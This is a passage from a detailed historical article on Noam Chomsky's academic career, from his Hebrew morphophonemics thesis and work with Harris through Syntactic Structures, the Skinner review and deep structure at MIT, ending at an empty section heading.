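# Noam Chomsky's professional life: from Penn and Harvard to MIT and Arizona

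## Study at Penn and Harvard, 1945 to 1955

Noam Chomsky (born in Philadelphia on December 7, 1928) is an American linguist. Between about 1948 and 1955 he worked out the idea of a generative grammar: an explicit system of rules that produces all the sentences of a language and no others, and gives each a structure. The idea changed the study of language and helped to found cognitive science. From the 1960s Chomsky also had a wide public as a critic of United States foreign policy. His academic posts were few and long:

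- 1945 to 1951: student at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), with an MA in 1951
- 1951 to 1955: member of the Harvard Society of Fellows, with a doctorate from Penn in 1955
- 1955 to 2002: faculty member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and emeritus professor since
- from 2017: laureate professor at the University of Arizona

### Structural linguistics

Chomsky entered the field of structural linguistics, the American school of the 1930s to 1950s that described a language by sorting the units in recorded speech according to where they occur. Students learned to work with a native speaker, often of an American Indian language such as Choctaw, and to analyze what they collected in a fixed order. They first grouped the sounds into phonemes (the units of sound that distinguish words), then identified morphemes (the smallest parts that carry meaning), and came to syntax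 last. In an interview with Schiffmann (2014), *The Interesting Part Is What Is Not Conscious*, Chomsky recalled that the steps had to stay separate, so a linguist could not use facts about syntax to analyze the sounds. The ideal was a discovery procedure, a mechanical method that would derive a language's grammar from recorded utterances.

The English p shows how the sorting works. Speakers release a puff of breath after the p of "pin" but not after the p of "spin". The breathy p occurs at the start of a word and the plain p after s, and neither occurs in the other's place, so the linguist groups them as one phoneme. But position alone is not enough to decide which sounds belong together. The plain p of "spin" and the breathy t of "tin" never share a position either, and nobody wants to call those one phoneme. Zellig Harris of Penn, a leading theorist of the school, took up this case in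 *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951). He preferred the grouping that allows the simplest general statement. If p is grouped with p and t with t, a single rule that adds a puff of breath at the start of a word covers both. Bruce Nevin goes through the passage in Kibbee's collection *Chomskyan (R)evolutions* (2010).

### Penn, Harris and Goodman

Chomsky entered Penn in 1945, at 16, living at home and teaching Hebrew to pay for his degree. His father, William Chomsky, was a scholar of medieval Hebrew grammar, and Noam had read his dissertation on the grammarian David Kimhi. The only freshman course he found engaging was Arabic, taught by Giorgio Levi della Vida, who had lost his professorship in Italy for refusing to take the Fascist oath. By his second year, Chomsky was thinking of dropping out and perhaps moving to a kibbutz in Palestine.

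In an account on the LINGUIST List website, Chomsky says he met Harris through shared political interests in 1946, when he was a 17-year-old sophomore. Biographers give 1947, and the surviving documents do not settle the date. Chomsky has said elsewhere that he was introduced to linguistics in 1947 through the proofs of Harris's *Methods*, yet Harris thanked him for help with those proofs in a preface signed in January 1947. Either Chomsky's memory is slightly off, as Nevin observes, or Harris revised the preface later. Nevin also reports that William Chomsky, a neighbor and friend of the Harris family, asked Harris in 1945 or 1946 to mentor his son, which could be true alongside Chomsky's own account.

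Chomsky did the proofreading before he took any course in linguistics. Harris suggested it as a way to learn the field and admitted him, while still an undergraduate, to his graduate seminars on discourse analysis, the application of structural methods to whole texts. Harris believed that the basic methods were complete, so his students spent little time on them. A small circle met separately, sometimes in Harris's New York apartment, and talked a good deal about politics. Chomsky now suspects that Harris was "subtly inducing me to go on in college".

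Harris also sent Chomsky to graduate courses outside linguistics, with the mathematician Nathan Fine and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman studied how to build a system of concepts on the fewest possible basic terms, and argued that we want a system to be economical for much the same reasons that we want a system at all. Chomsky applied that argument to grammars and cited Goodman for it in his thesis.

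### The Hebrew thesis

Harris suggested a structural analysis of Modern Hebrew for Chomsky's undergraduate thesis. Chomsky began working through the prescribed steps with a native speaker. He told Schiffmann that after a couple of weeks the exercise looked "totally ridiculous" because, apart from the phonetics, which did not interest him, he knew every answer before he asked the question. He stopped working with the speaker and began to write rules that would generate the forms.

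The BA version dates from 1949 and the MA version from June 1951. Chomsky had revised the text again by that December, after discussions with the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and this last version was published as *Morphophonemics of Modern Hebrew* (1979). It differs greatly from the thesis that Penn accepted, as Peter Daniels shows in *Chomsky 1951a and Chomsky 1951b* (2010).

Morphophonemics is the study of how morphemes change their sounds when they combine, as when the f of "leaf" becomes v in "leaves". In the introduction, Chomsky separates the "discovery" of the grammatical sentences from their "description", assumes the discovery is done, and works only on the description. His grammar starts from the symbol "Sentence". A sketch of the syntax expands this symbol into a string of morphemes, and about 45 numbered statements, applied in order, turn that string into phonemes. The first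 rule of the syntax allows a sentence to contain another sentence, so a finite set of rules yields an unlimited number of sentences.

The word *mlaxot*, "queens", illustrates the method. Hebrew builds most words by fitting vowels into a root of consonants. The root here is m-l-K. The capital K stands for an abstract consonant that speakers pronounce as k in *malka* ("queen") and as x, the ch of Scottish "loch", in *mlaxot*. The derivation begins with this root, a vowel pattern that supplies a single a, and markers for feminine and plural.

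| Statement | Resulting form | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | malK + feminine + plural | The vowel goes into the root |
| 12 | malaK + feminine + plural | A second a appears before the last root consonant |
| 12′ | malaK-im + feminine | The plural marker becomes the ending -im |
| 13 | malaK-o:t | With a feminine noun, -im becomes -o:t (the colon marks length) |
| 23 | mlaK-o:t | The first vowel drops out |
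| 34 | mlaxo:t | K becomes x |
| 35 | mlaxó:t | The stress settles on the last vowel |
| 44 | mlaxót | The length mark disappears |

The order of the statements matters. For example, the verb *kibel* ("he received") has the abstract form kiB:el, with a long B. Statement 34 turns a long B into b, but a short B between vowels into v. Statement 44 removes length. Applied in that order, they give kib:el and then *kibel*. In the reverse order, statement 44 shortens the B first, so statement 34 turns it into v and produces the incorrect form *kivel*. Chomsky gives similar arguments for dozens of pairs of statements. In some cases the reverse order produces a wrong form, and in others it requires a longer rule to produce the right one.

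In his thesis, Chomsky measured a grammar's simplicity by its length. He first fixed the notation, including brackets that combine similar rules into one, and then ranked shorter grammars above longer ones. If two were equally long, he preferred the one with the shorter average derivation. The June version was looser. According to Nevin, it had four criteria, including similarity between statements, and the linguist had to trade them off against one another. In the December version, Chomsky showed that exchanging any two neighboring statements would make the grammar more complex, but he granted that some larger rearrangement, or starting again in different terms, might still produce a simpler one.

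A discovery procedure justifies each unit by the steps that led to it from the recordings, but no recording of *mlaxot* contains a K, an -im or a vowel between the m and the l. Chomsky posited these units because they made the grammar shorter. One root could now serve for both *malka* and *mlaxot*, and the statements that linked the two would also apply to many other words. How a linguist had found a grammar no longer mattered, as long as it generated the right forms and was shorter than the alternatives.

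Chomsky did not yet see this as a break. He assumed Harris had to be right, and kept trying to repair the discovery procedures until about 1953, when he published one attempt in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He told Schiffmann that the generative work was "kind of like a private hobby". He recalls only one person looking at the syntax in the thesis, the linguist Henry Hoenigswald.

### The Society of Fellows and the long manuscript

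With Goodman's encouragement, Chomsky applied to Harvard's Society of Fellows, which gives young scholars several years for their own research. He arrived in September 1951, according to The Tech's *Reflecting on Noam Chomsky's 66 years at MIT*. He was drawn partly by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who argued that a scientific theory is tested as a whole against experience, and that overall simplicity helps to decide which part to change when something does not fit. This view suited Chomsky, who already judged grammars as wholes. J. L. Austin, a visitor from Oxford who closely studied what English speakers would and would not say, also influenced him strongly.

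Chomsky and two other young scholars, the linguist Morris Halle and Eric Lenneberg, who later helped to found the biology of language, met in Cambridge in 1951. None of them believed in structural linguistics or in behaviorism, the doctrine then dominant in American psychology, which explained behavior through training and habit. They read European studies of animal behavior together and came to think of a language as a biological property of its speaker. Chomsky reasoned that if languages could differ without limit, a child could not learn any of them, because nobody can generalize from examples without some prior framework. Goodman disagreed, because he thought that people's past use of words could serve as that framework. Chomsky's argument was the origin of what he later called universal grammar, the inborn capacity that limits which languages a child can learn.

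The more English Chomsky examined, the less justified the ban on mixing levels seemed. In standard American speech the middle consonants of "writer" and "rider" sound the same, and the words differ in the vowel. A structuralist could therefore record only a difference of vowels. With ordered rules, as in the Hebrew thesis, a linguist can start from "write" and "ride", adjust the vowel to the t or the d, and then merge the two consonants. Stress led to the same conclusion. Halle had noticed that Roman Jakobson, a Russian-born linguist at Harvard, made all kinds of mistakes in English pronunciation but never got the stress and pitch of a sentence wrong. Halle and Chomsky took this as a sign that speakers were following rules, and found that they could predict quite complex contours from the syntax.

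Syntax itself needed something new. Around 1952 Chomsky noticed that English auxiliary verbs come with endings that surface one word further on: "have" brings the -en of "has eaten", and "be" brings the -ing of "is reading". Rules that only divide a sentence into phrases, and phrases into smaller parts, do not naturally keep "be" and "-ing" together when another word stands between them. A rule that moves the ending does. Chomsky's name for a rule of this kind, which turns one sentence structure into another, was a transformation. (In the Hebrew thesis he had used "transformation statement" loosely, for any rule that rewrites one string as another.)

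By 1955 he had put all this into *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, a typescript of roughly 1,000 pages that circulated in mimeographed copies. Its first set of rules divides sentences into phrases and produces a finite number of abstract structures. Transformations then alter these structures or join them, as when "I know it" and "the man left" combine into "I know that the man left". Joining structures allows for endless sentences, a capacity that came from the first syntactic rule in the Hebrew thesis. As Nevin reads it, the work's purpose was to establish how a linguist can tell which of several possible grammars of a language is correct. For that Chomsky needed a general theory of what form any grammar can take, since a linguist cannot compare two grammars by length if each has its own notation.

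Penn gave Chomsky a doctorate in 1955 for one chapter of the manuscript, "Transformational Analysis", although he had not been registered as a student there for four years. The degree exempted him from military service. MIT hired him that year. A publisher declined the full manuscript, and it did not appear as a book until 1975, after much rewriting.

### The debt to Harris

Harris was using the word "transformation" before Chomsky, and a former student remembered him teaching the idea in the late 1930s. The two men meant different things by it, as an active sentence and its passive show:

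- The cat chased the mouse.
- The mouse was chased by the cat.

Harris defined a transformation as a relation between types of sentence. He would compare which words can occur together in active sentences and in passive ones. "The cat chased the mouse" is natural in both forms, and "The theorem chased the mouse" is equally odd in both. Because the word choices match, each active sentence corresponds to a passive one. Both are ordinary sentences, and neither is more basic than the other.

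For Chomsky, both sentences come from an abstract structure that nobody utters, in which the cat is the chaser and the mouse is what it chases. If the passive rule does not apply, other rules turn this structure into the active sentence. If it does apply, it moves the mouse to the front, adds a form of "be" and the ending that goes with it, and puts the cat after "by". This explains why "the mouse" is the grammatical subject of the second sentence even though the mouse is still the one being chased, a fact that the correspondence only describes. Chomsky told Schiffmann that he had tried for a long time to make Harris's approach to the passive work before deciding that it was not the right one.

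Nevin makes the fullest case for continuity. He quotes a letter of December 1950 in which Harris told a colleague that he had given Chomsky his own Hebrew material the year before, and he concludes that the thesis reworks Harris's description without acknowledgment. The letter is good evidence that Chomsky had the material by the time of the MA version, but weaker evidence about the origin of the project, since Chomsky was working on the thesis by 1948 and knew Hebrew well himself. Nevin has better evidence from the long manuscript that the break with Harris was less clean at the time than it later seemed. In the 1956 text, Chomsky still wrote that the possibilities of Harris's kind of analysis "show no sign of having been exhausted", a passage absent from the book of 1975.

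Harris did not quite hold the position that Chomsky was moving away from. He wrote in *Methods* that his procedures were "not a plan for obtaining data or for field work", and that linguists in practice rely on guesses and short cuts. The procedures were meant to check a result, however the linguist had reached it. According to Nevin, it was Chomsky who wanted a mechanical method of discovery and read one into the book.

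The originality of Chomsky's rule ordering is also disputed. Leonard Bloomfield, the most influential American linguist of the previous generation, had used ordered rules in "Menomini Morphophonemics" (1939), a study of an Algonquian language. Chomsky said as late as 1997 that he had no access to the paper when he wrote the thesis. In *Remarks on the origins of morphophonemics in American structuralist linguistics*, the historian Koerner (2003) disputes the suggestion that the model was therefore more or less original with him. Harris had cited Bloomfield's paper in *Methods*, which Chomsky proofread, though this does not show that Chomsky followed up the citation. The linguist James Kilbury noticed in the 1970s that their aims also differed, since Bloomfield gave an order that works while Chomsky tried to prove that the order was necessary.

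Personal loyalties affect the argument. Nevin studied under Harris and organized a symposium at Penn in his honor. Chomsky declined to take part in the symposium or the accompanying book, though The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Parsing the Influence of Zellig Harris* adds that he has often acknowledged Harris's influence. Chomsky describes generative grammar as a solitary sideline that hardly anyone read. His account fits the Penn years better than the Harvard ones, when he had Halle and Lenneberg to talk to. It is also compatible with his owing Harris a great deal for his training, his choice of topics and his respect for simplicity. The abstract structure beneath the sentence is harder to trace to Harris, and on this point Nevin's argument supports Chomsky. Nevin insists that Harris's and Chomsky's transformations share little beyond their subject matter, and that Chomsky took the term from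 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If Nevin is right, Chomsky is very unlikely to have taken the central device of his theory from Harris.

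## MIT and Syntactic Structures, 1955 to 1960

### The job at MIT

Chomsky left the Society of Fellows in 1955 with a doctorate and, as he remembers it, no recognized field in which to look for a job. He and Halle give different accounts of how MIT came to hire him. Halle, who already taught languages there, told MIT News that he asked the head of his department that summer, "Why don't we hire Chomsky?" Chomsky credits Jakobson. In MIT's *Noam Chomsky*, an interview recorded in 2009, he recalls that Jakobson sent him to Jerome Wiesner, the head of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, who offered him a place on a project to translate languages by computer. Chomsky replied that the project made no sense, that only brute force could solve the problem, and that he would not work on it. Wiesner liked the answer and hired him for the project anyway.

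Both accounts can be true, because Chomsky's post was split between the Department of Modern Languages, which Halle's story concerns, and the laboratory, which Chomsky's own story concerns. He signed the preface of his first book from both. For the department, he taught cram courses that helped doctoral students "fake their way through" reading exams in French and German, and later an undergraduate course on linguistics and philosophy. The laboratory, funded largely by the military, occupied a temporary wartime building where engineers, psychologists and linguists worked next door to one another.

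The laboratory's quarterly reports show what Chomsky did on the translation project. In January 1956 he and Victor Yngve were the project's two professors. The group's statement of aims, *Mechanical Translation*, covered both practical work on translating German into English and research on "the theory of language". Chomsky's own reports are theoretical and contain no translation. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, from July 1956, argues that finite-state machines, which are a simple kind, cannot generate English. *Some Properties of Phrase Structure Grammars* (1958) proves theorems about what different restrictions on grammatical rules exclude.

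At least once, he contributed something closer to the project's purpose. Lees (1957), in *Structural Grammars*, cites a group memorandum of August 12, 1955, by Chomsky and a colleague named Lukoff, on how to construct the German verb phrase. Robert Lees, who had joined the project in 1956, developed their suggestion into rules for all the verb phrases in German main clauses. Chomsky's recollection that he ignored translation is therefore slightly too strong, though the reports mostly support it. His theory was also relevant to the project, because Yngve (1957), in *Present Status of the Research*, wanted to translate whole sentences using an adequate linguistic description, which grammars like Chomsky's were meant to supply.

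Bar-Hillel, the logician who had discussed the Hebrew thesis with Chomsky, also doubted machine translation. According to his survey (Bar-Hillel, 1959), American research in the field cost about $1.5 million in 1958. He argued in an appendix that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible.

### From the long manuscript to the short book

Jakobson also encouraged Chomsky to submit *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory* to MIT's press in 1955. The reviewers rejected the manuscript because it did not seem to fit any known field. In *On Language and Humanity*, Chomsky described their comment to Amy Brand as "rather sensible". About twenty copies went to friends.

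Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the book that made his name, began as notes for his undergraduate course. Cornelis van Schooneveld, a Dutch linguist who edited a series of short monographs for the publisher Mouton in The Hague, saw the notes on a visit to MIT in 1956 and offered to publish an expanded version. Chomsky sent him the final text that August, and the 117-page book came out the following February. A more technical version of the book's central argument, *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), had appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on information theory.

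### A grammar as a device

Chomsky defines a language as a set of sentences, each of finite length and built from a finite set of elements, and a grammar as a device that generates exactly that set of sentences. A linguist first tests a grammar on clear cases, checking that it generates "John ate a sandwich" but not "Sandwich a ate John." When speakers are unsure whether a string of words is a sentence, the linguist counts it as one if the simplest grammar that handles the clear cases generates it.

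Chomsky compares a grammar to the part of chemistry that determines which compounds are possible. Such a theory covers every possible compound without explaining how to make or analyze any particular one. Likewise, a grammar "generates" sentences without describing how a speaker produces them or a listener understands them.

The book also makes public Chomsky's break with discovery procedures. He describes two weaker things that a linguist could require of a general theory instead. One is a decision procedure, which determines whether a given grammar is the best one for a body of utterances. The other is an evaluation procedure, which determines which of two grammars is better for those utterances.

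Chomsky asks only for an evaluation procedure. He doubts that discovery procedures will ever answer the important questions, and he lists Harris's *Methods* and his own 1953 paper among the works that pursued them.

### Why a finite-state grammar fails

The simplest device in the book is a finite-state grammar, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that produces one word each time it moves from one state to another. Its current state is its only record of the words so far. The machine can produce "the man comes" and "the men come". With a loop that returns to the same state, it can also produce "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on without end.

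That record is too small for some very simple languages. One such language has the sentences ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with as many b's as a's. Suppose a machine with k states generates all of them.

1. Take the first k + 1 sentences, which begin with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k + 1 a's. For each, note which state the machine is in after the last a.
2. There are k + 1 sentences and only k states, so two sentences with different numbers of a's, say i and j, must share a state.
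3. From the shared state the machine can finish the second sentence by producing j b's. It can do so however it reached that state.
4. It can therefore produce i a's followed by j b's, which is not a sentence of the language.

Any machine that generates every sentence of this language therefore generates wrong ones too, and adding states only postpones the error.

English has similar nested pairs. "If" requires a later "then", and "either" requires a later "or". A whole sentence can stand between the two words of a pair, and that sentence can contain another pair, as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk." The pairs close in the reverse of their opening order. If nesting has no limit, no fixed number of states is enough to record which pairs are still open.

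Nobody nests such pairs ten deep, and Chomsky concedes that a limit on depth would make English a finite-state language, just as a ban on sentences of more than a million words would. But the resulting grammar would be little better than a list, because it would have to repeat the same pattern for every permitted depth when a single rule could cover them all.

### Phrase structure

The next device is a phrase structure grammar, which divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller parts. In the book's first example, NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, T for the article and N for noun, and each arrow is an instruction to rewrite one symbol:

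- Sentence → NP + VP
- NP → T + N
- VP → Verb + NP
- T → the
- N → man, ball
- Verb → hit, took

The rules rewrite "Sentence" as NP + VP, then T + N + VP, then T + N + Verb + NP. Expanding the remaining NP and filling in the words produces "the man hit the ball". The derivation also shows which words form a phrase, since a phrase must come from a single symbol. "Hit the ball" qualifies because it all comes from VP, but no single symbol produces "man hit".

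Two rules, Z → ab and Z → aZb, generate the language that the finite-state machine could not. Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives aZb, aaZbb and aaabbb. Each step adds one a and one b, so their numbers always match. Rules of the same kind can generate the nested pairs of English.

Phrases also explain facts that a word-by-word description would miss. "And" normally joins phrases of the same type. We can combine two sentences about where a scene was set into "the scene of the movie and of the play was in Chicago". We cannot form "the liner sailed down the and tugboat chugged up the river", because the pieces on each side of "and" are not phrases. In *Three Models* Chomsky adds the example "they are flying planes". The rules derive it in two ways, one for each meaning, with either "are flying" as the verb or "flying planes" as a noun phrase.

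### Transformations

Chomsky argued that a phrase structure grammar of English would be needlessly complicated. His main example was the auxiliary, on which he had been working since about 1952. He wrote that he did not know whether such a grammar could generate English.

Verb groups such as "takes", "has taken", "will take" and "has been taking" look like a long list with many restrictions. Chomsky derives them from one rule:

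Aux → C (M) (have + en) (be + ing)

C is the marker for tense and agreement, and every verb group must have one. M is a modal verb such as "will" or "can". The items in parentheses are optional but must stay in this order, so there are eight combinations. (Chomsky first gives the rule with a fourth option, be + en, for the passive, then removes it later in the book.) The rule keeps each ending beside its auxiliary until a transformation moves it onto the next verb.

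| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Phrase structure rules | the + man + Aux + read + the + book |
| Expand Aux with C, have + en and be + ing | the + man + C + have + en + be + ing + read + the + book |
| C becomes -s after a singular subject | the + man + s + have + en + be + ing + read + the + book |
| Each ending moves past the verb after it | the + man + have + s + be + en + read + ing + the + book |
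| Rules for the form of words | the man has been reading the book |

A phrase structure rule rewrites one symbol at a time, regardless of how the string was derived. The rule that moves endings swaps two elements, but only if the second is a verb, so it needs information from earlier in the derivation.

The passive gives a further reason for transformations. English allows "John admires sincerity" but not "sincerity admires John". In the passive the restriction runs the other way, so "sincerity is admired by John" is fine. A phrase structure grammar that produced both kinds of sentence directly would have to state every such restriction twice, once in each order. Chomsky states them once, for the active, and adds a transformation:

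NP₁ – Aux – V – NP₂ becomes NP₂ – Aux + be + en – V – by + NP₁

The passive transformation turns the structure of "the men have read the book" into the + book + C + have + en + be + en + read + by + the + men. The agreement rule applies next, and since the subject is now singular, C becomes -s. The endings then move, giving "the book has been read by the men". If agreement came first, the result would be "the book have been read by the men". As in the Hebrew thesis, the order of the rules is part of the explanation.

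Some transformations, like the one that moves verb endings, are obligatory, while others, like the passive, are optional. Chomsky calls the sentences that need only obligatory transformations the kernel of the language. The phrase structure rules only have to account for these simple sentences, and transformations build all the others from the structures that underlie the kernel.

The case for transformations rests on simplicity, so a rival grammar could weaken it. The same laboratory published one a few years later. Harman (1963), in *Generative Grammars Without Transformation Rules*, describes a phrase structure grammar that generates roughly the same sentences as the most comprehensive transformational grammar of English he knew. Transformations were therefore not necessary merely to produce the right sentences. A list of those sentences cannot settle whether transformations better describe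 the relations between them.

### Pullum on the mathematics

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum argued in 2011 that admirers of *Syntactic Structures* had greatly overrated its mathematics. The book contains no proof that finite-state grammars cannot generate English, and Pullum doubted that Chomsky had ever given a sound one. Chomsky called the book's passage on this "a rough indication" of a proof and referred readers to *Three Models*.

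The proof there has a gap. Chomsky says that two positions in a sentence depend on each other if changing the symbol at the first makes the sentence ungrammatical and a further change at the second makes it grammatical again. He then wrongly states that a sentence with m separate dependencies, arranged so that all the first positions precede all the second ones, requires a machine with at least 2ᵐ states. The language of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's is a counterexample. Changing any letter makes the number of a's odd, and changing another makes it even again, so a long enough string can have any number of dependencies. Yet a machine with two states, one for even and one for odd, generates the whole language.

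Another argument supports the same conclusion, that English is not a finite-state language. If it were, the English sentences that fit any finite-state pattern would also form a finite-state language, because a single finite-state machine can check both conditions at once. One such pattern is any number of "if"s, then "it rains", then any number of repetitions of "then it floods". If the only English sentences that fit it are those with equal numbers of "if" and "then", the counting proof for the a's and b's applies to them too. One can still dispute the linguistic premise that English includes such sentences at every depth and excludes the mismatched ones.

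Pullum also faulted the book for not citing the logician Emil Post. Chomsky's rewriting rules descend from systems that Post devised to formalize mathematical proof, and Post had proved, more than ten years earlier, the first theorems on how restricting the form of such rules affects what they can generate. Pullum found Chomsky's additions to these systems, above all the transformations, poorly defined. The book leaves their full definition to the unpublished manuscript, which few of its first readers could consult.

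### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Before it describes any grammar, *Syntactic Structures* considers whether something simpler could separate sentences from non-sentences. A collection of recorded utterances cannot, because speakers constantly produce and understand new ones. To rule out meaning and statistics as well, Chomsky offers two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
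- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, yet any English speaker recognizes the first as grammatical. People read it with normal sentence intonation and remember it easily, but they read the second as a list of unrelated words. So being grammatical is different from being meaningful. Chomsky also assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule both out as "equally 'remote' from English", although only one is ungrammatical.

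In *Three Models*, Chomsky argued against a type of model from communication theory that gives each word a probability based on the few words before it. He argued that taking more of the preceding words into account would not help, because the model would exclude ever more grammatical sentences as improbable and still admit vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, a survey of language processing as of about 2001, lists this argument as one commonly cited reason why data-driven work on language fell out of favor in the late 1950s.

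Chomsky's argument is weak in assuming that sentences never observed are equally improbable, because a model can estimate the probability of an unseen combination of words from similar ones. The training text might not contain "colorless green", but the model can group both words with other adjectives, and English often puts two adjectives before a noun. Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist at AT&T, tested the claim in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000). He trained a Markov model, a statistical model related to the finite-state machine, on newspaper text. It gave Chomsky's sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical orders of the same words, as *Construct a Sentence with Multiple Specified Words* (2022) recounts.

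Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) adds that most later language models also prefer the grammatical string, and attributes the disagreement to Chomsky's loose use of "probability". He had in mind a model that counts whole sentences and therefore gives every unseen sentence a probability of zero. The famous sentence is a poor test of the newest models because their training text includes many discussions of it. New sentences of the same kind are a fairer test, and *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) reports that ChatGPT relied on frequent word combinations when asked to write some.

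The broader claim that grammaticality is not probability does not depend on this pair of strings. A long, unusual sentence can be grammatical and still less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Chomsky also anticipated models based on word classes. In a footnote he observed that a speaker can put more adjectives before "house" than anyone has ever used in a row, which makes even the sequence of classes new. He did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax. He told Brand that in the early 1950s he and the information theorist Peter Elias had sorted words into categories by a partly statistical method, doing the calculations by hand.

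Linguists still disagree about how closely grammar and probability are related. Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed in 2017 that a theory of grammar could be based on the probability of word strings, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*. Adger (2017) writes in *The Autonomy of Syntax* that readers often misunderstand Chomsky, who treats syntax as a system of its own but does not deny that it interacts with probability or meaning.

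### Lees's review and the attack on Skinner

Chomsky recalls that linguists did not welcome his work, so he published in engineering journals. One early survey, he says, mentioned his book only in a footnote, as "Dutch linguistics". Yet within months *Language*, the leading American journal in the field, published an essay-length review of the book by Lees. The journal's editor, Bernard Bloch, was himself a prominent structuralist. Lees praised the book as a serious attempt at a theory of language like the theories of chemistry and biology, with explicit consequences that linguists could check against new data. The review brought the book to the attention of linguists who might never have come across a Mouton monograph. Lees was not an outsider, however, since he worked with Chomsky and was already applying Chomsky's grammar to German.

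Psychologists came to know Chomsky through his review of *Verbal Behavior*, a 1957 book by the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the time. The manuscript had circulated in Cambridge for years, and Chomsky remembers people treating it almost as a Bible. He wrote the review in 1957, and *Language* published it in 1959.

Skinner wanted to explain speech with concepts that have clear meanings in animal experiments. There, a stimulus can be a light, a response is a press on a bar, and reinforcement is a food pellet that makes the animal press more often. Chomsky argued that the concepts lose this clarity when Skinner extends them to conversation. If a painting prompts someone to say "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to some property of the painting. But the viewer could also have said that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low. We learn which property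 was the "stimulus" only by hearing the response, so we can't use the stimulus to predict the response. Skinner likewise stretches "reinforcement" to cover a writer's hope of finding readers in a later century. Chomsky concluded that Skinner's account is false if its terms are taken literally, and that otherwise it only restates in scientific-sounding language what we already say with words like "want" and "refer to".

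The best-known behaviorist reply came in 1970 from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale. He complained that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviorist doctrines, some of which Skinner had rejected. He also argued that Skinner's book put forward the hypothesis that the principles found in the laboratory are enough to explain speech, and that Chomsky had produced no evidence against it. MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky had blurred the differences between Skinner and other behaviorists. His defense is a weaker answer to Chomsky's objection about stimuli, because a hypothesis needs a way to identify the causes of a remark before the speaker makes it.

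The review also brought attention to a neglected psychology paper. Around 1950 the neuroscientist Karl Lashley had argued that chains of stimulus and response could not explain how complex behavior is organized. Chomsky had worked at the same university as Lashley but learned of the paper only later, from the art historian Meyer Schapiro. When he discussed it in his review, he could find no earlier reference to it.

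## From MIT's linguistics program to the University of Arizona, 1961 to 2026

### The graduate program and the professorships

When Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, MIT offered no degree in linguistics, and Lees took his doctorate there in electrical engineering. In the fall of 1960, Wiesner and William Locke, the head of modern languages, proposed a graduate program with Chomsky and Halle on its faculty. According to MIT News, nobody recruited students, yet six arrived in September 1961 and at least seven more a year later. The program awarded its first doctorates in 1965. Halle recalled that within a few years, "much to everyone's surprise", The New York Times reported that the program ranked first.

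Chomsky recalled a common belief in the 1950s that linguistics would be finished once every language had a structural description. The new program gave students a different kind of work. They could test each other's proposed rules because a generative grammar makes predictions about sentences that nobody has recorded. MIT Linguistics still describes explicit rules as a distinctive feature of the program, because they make rival accounts easier to compare.

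MIT made Chomsky a full professor in 1961. He became the first holder of the Ferrari P. Ward chair in 1966 and an Institute Professor in 1976. The last date comes from the biography that MIT published in 2002, and it fits an MIT News report that Halle took over the Ward chair in 1976. Linguistics and philosophy merged into one department the same year.

Institute Professor is MIT's highest faculty honor. Holders report to the provost instead of a department head and do not have to teach, according to MIT Technology Review's *Institute Professors* (2005). Colleagues nominate a candidate in secret, a committee with some members from outside MIT evaluates the case, and the executive committee of MIT's governing board decides. There were 15 Institute Professors in 2005. *Douglas Lauffenburger named Institute Professor* (Trafton and Chu, 2026) puts the number at 12, excluding retirees.

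### Deep structure

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky rebuilt the grammar of 1957 and gave meaning a place in it. Phrase structure rules and a dictionary now produce a deep structure for each sentence, and further rules work out the meaning from that. Transformations turn the deep structure into a surface structure, which determines the pronunciation. Chomsky used sentences like these to show why a grammar needs both:

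- I expected a specialist to examine John.
- I expected John to be examined by a specialist.
- I persuaded a specialist to examine John.
- I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist.

The two sentences with "expected" mean the same thing, but the two with "persuaded" differ because I talked to the specialist in one and to John in the other. Yet the two verbs seem to occur in identical patterns on the surface.

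In Chomsky's analysis, the object of "expected" is a whole sentence, "a specialist examines John". Making that sentence passive does not change who examines whom. "Persuaded" takes a person as well as a sentence, so the deep structure of "I persuaded a specialist to examine John" is roughly "I persuaded a specialist" plus "a specialist examines John". A transformation deletes the repeated "a specialist", which hides the difference between the two verbs.

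The kernel of simple sentences lost its role. Optional transformations no longer produced questions and negatives, because the deep structure already contained a marker for them. The phrase structure rules could again put one sentence inside another, as they had in the Hebrew thesis, so transformations did not have to join separate structures.

Chomsky also distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Under this distinction, a sentence with ten nested "if"s is grammatical even though no listener has the memory to follow it.

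An example from *Syntactic Structures* soon helped cast doubt on the claim that deep structure alone determines meaning. "Everyone in the room knows at least two languages" allows each person to know a different pair, while "At least two languages are known by everyone in the room" suggests that they all share the same two. If both sentences have the same deep structure, something else must contribute to the meaning. George Lakoff and other former allies responded by making deep structure increasingly like a representation of meaning, an approach called generative semantics. Chomsky rejected it and in the early 1970s revised his theory to let surface structure affect meaning too.

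### Universal grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

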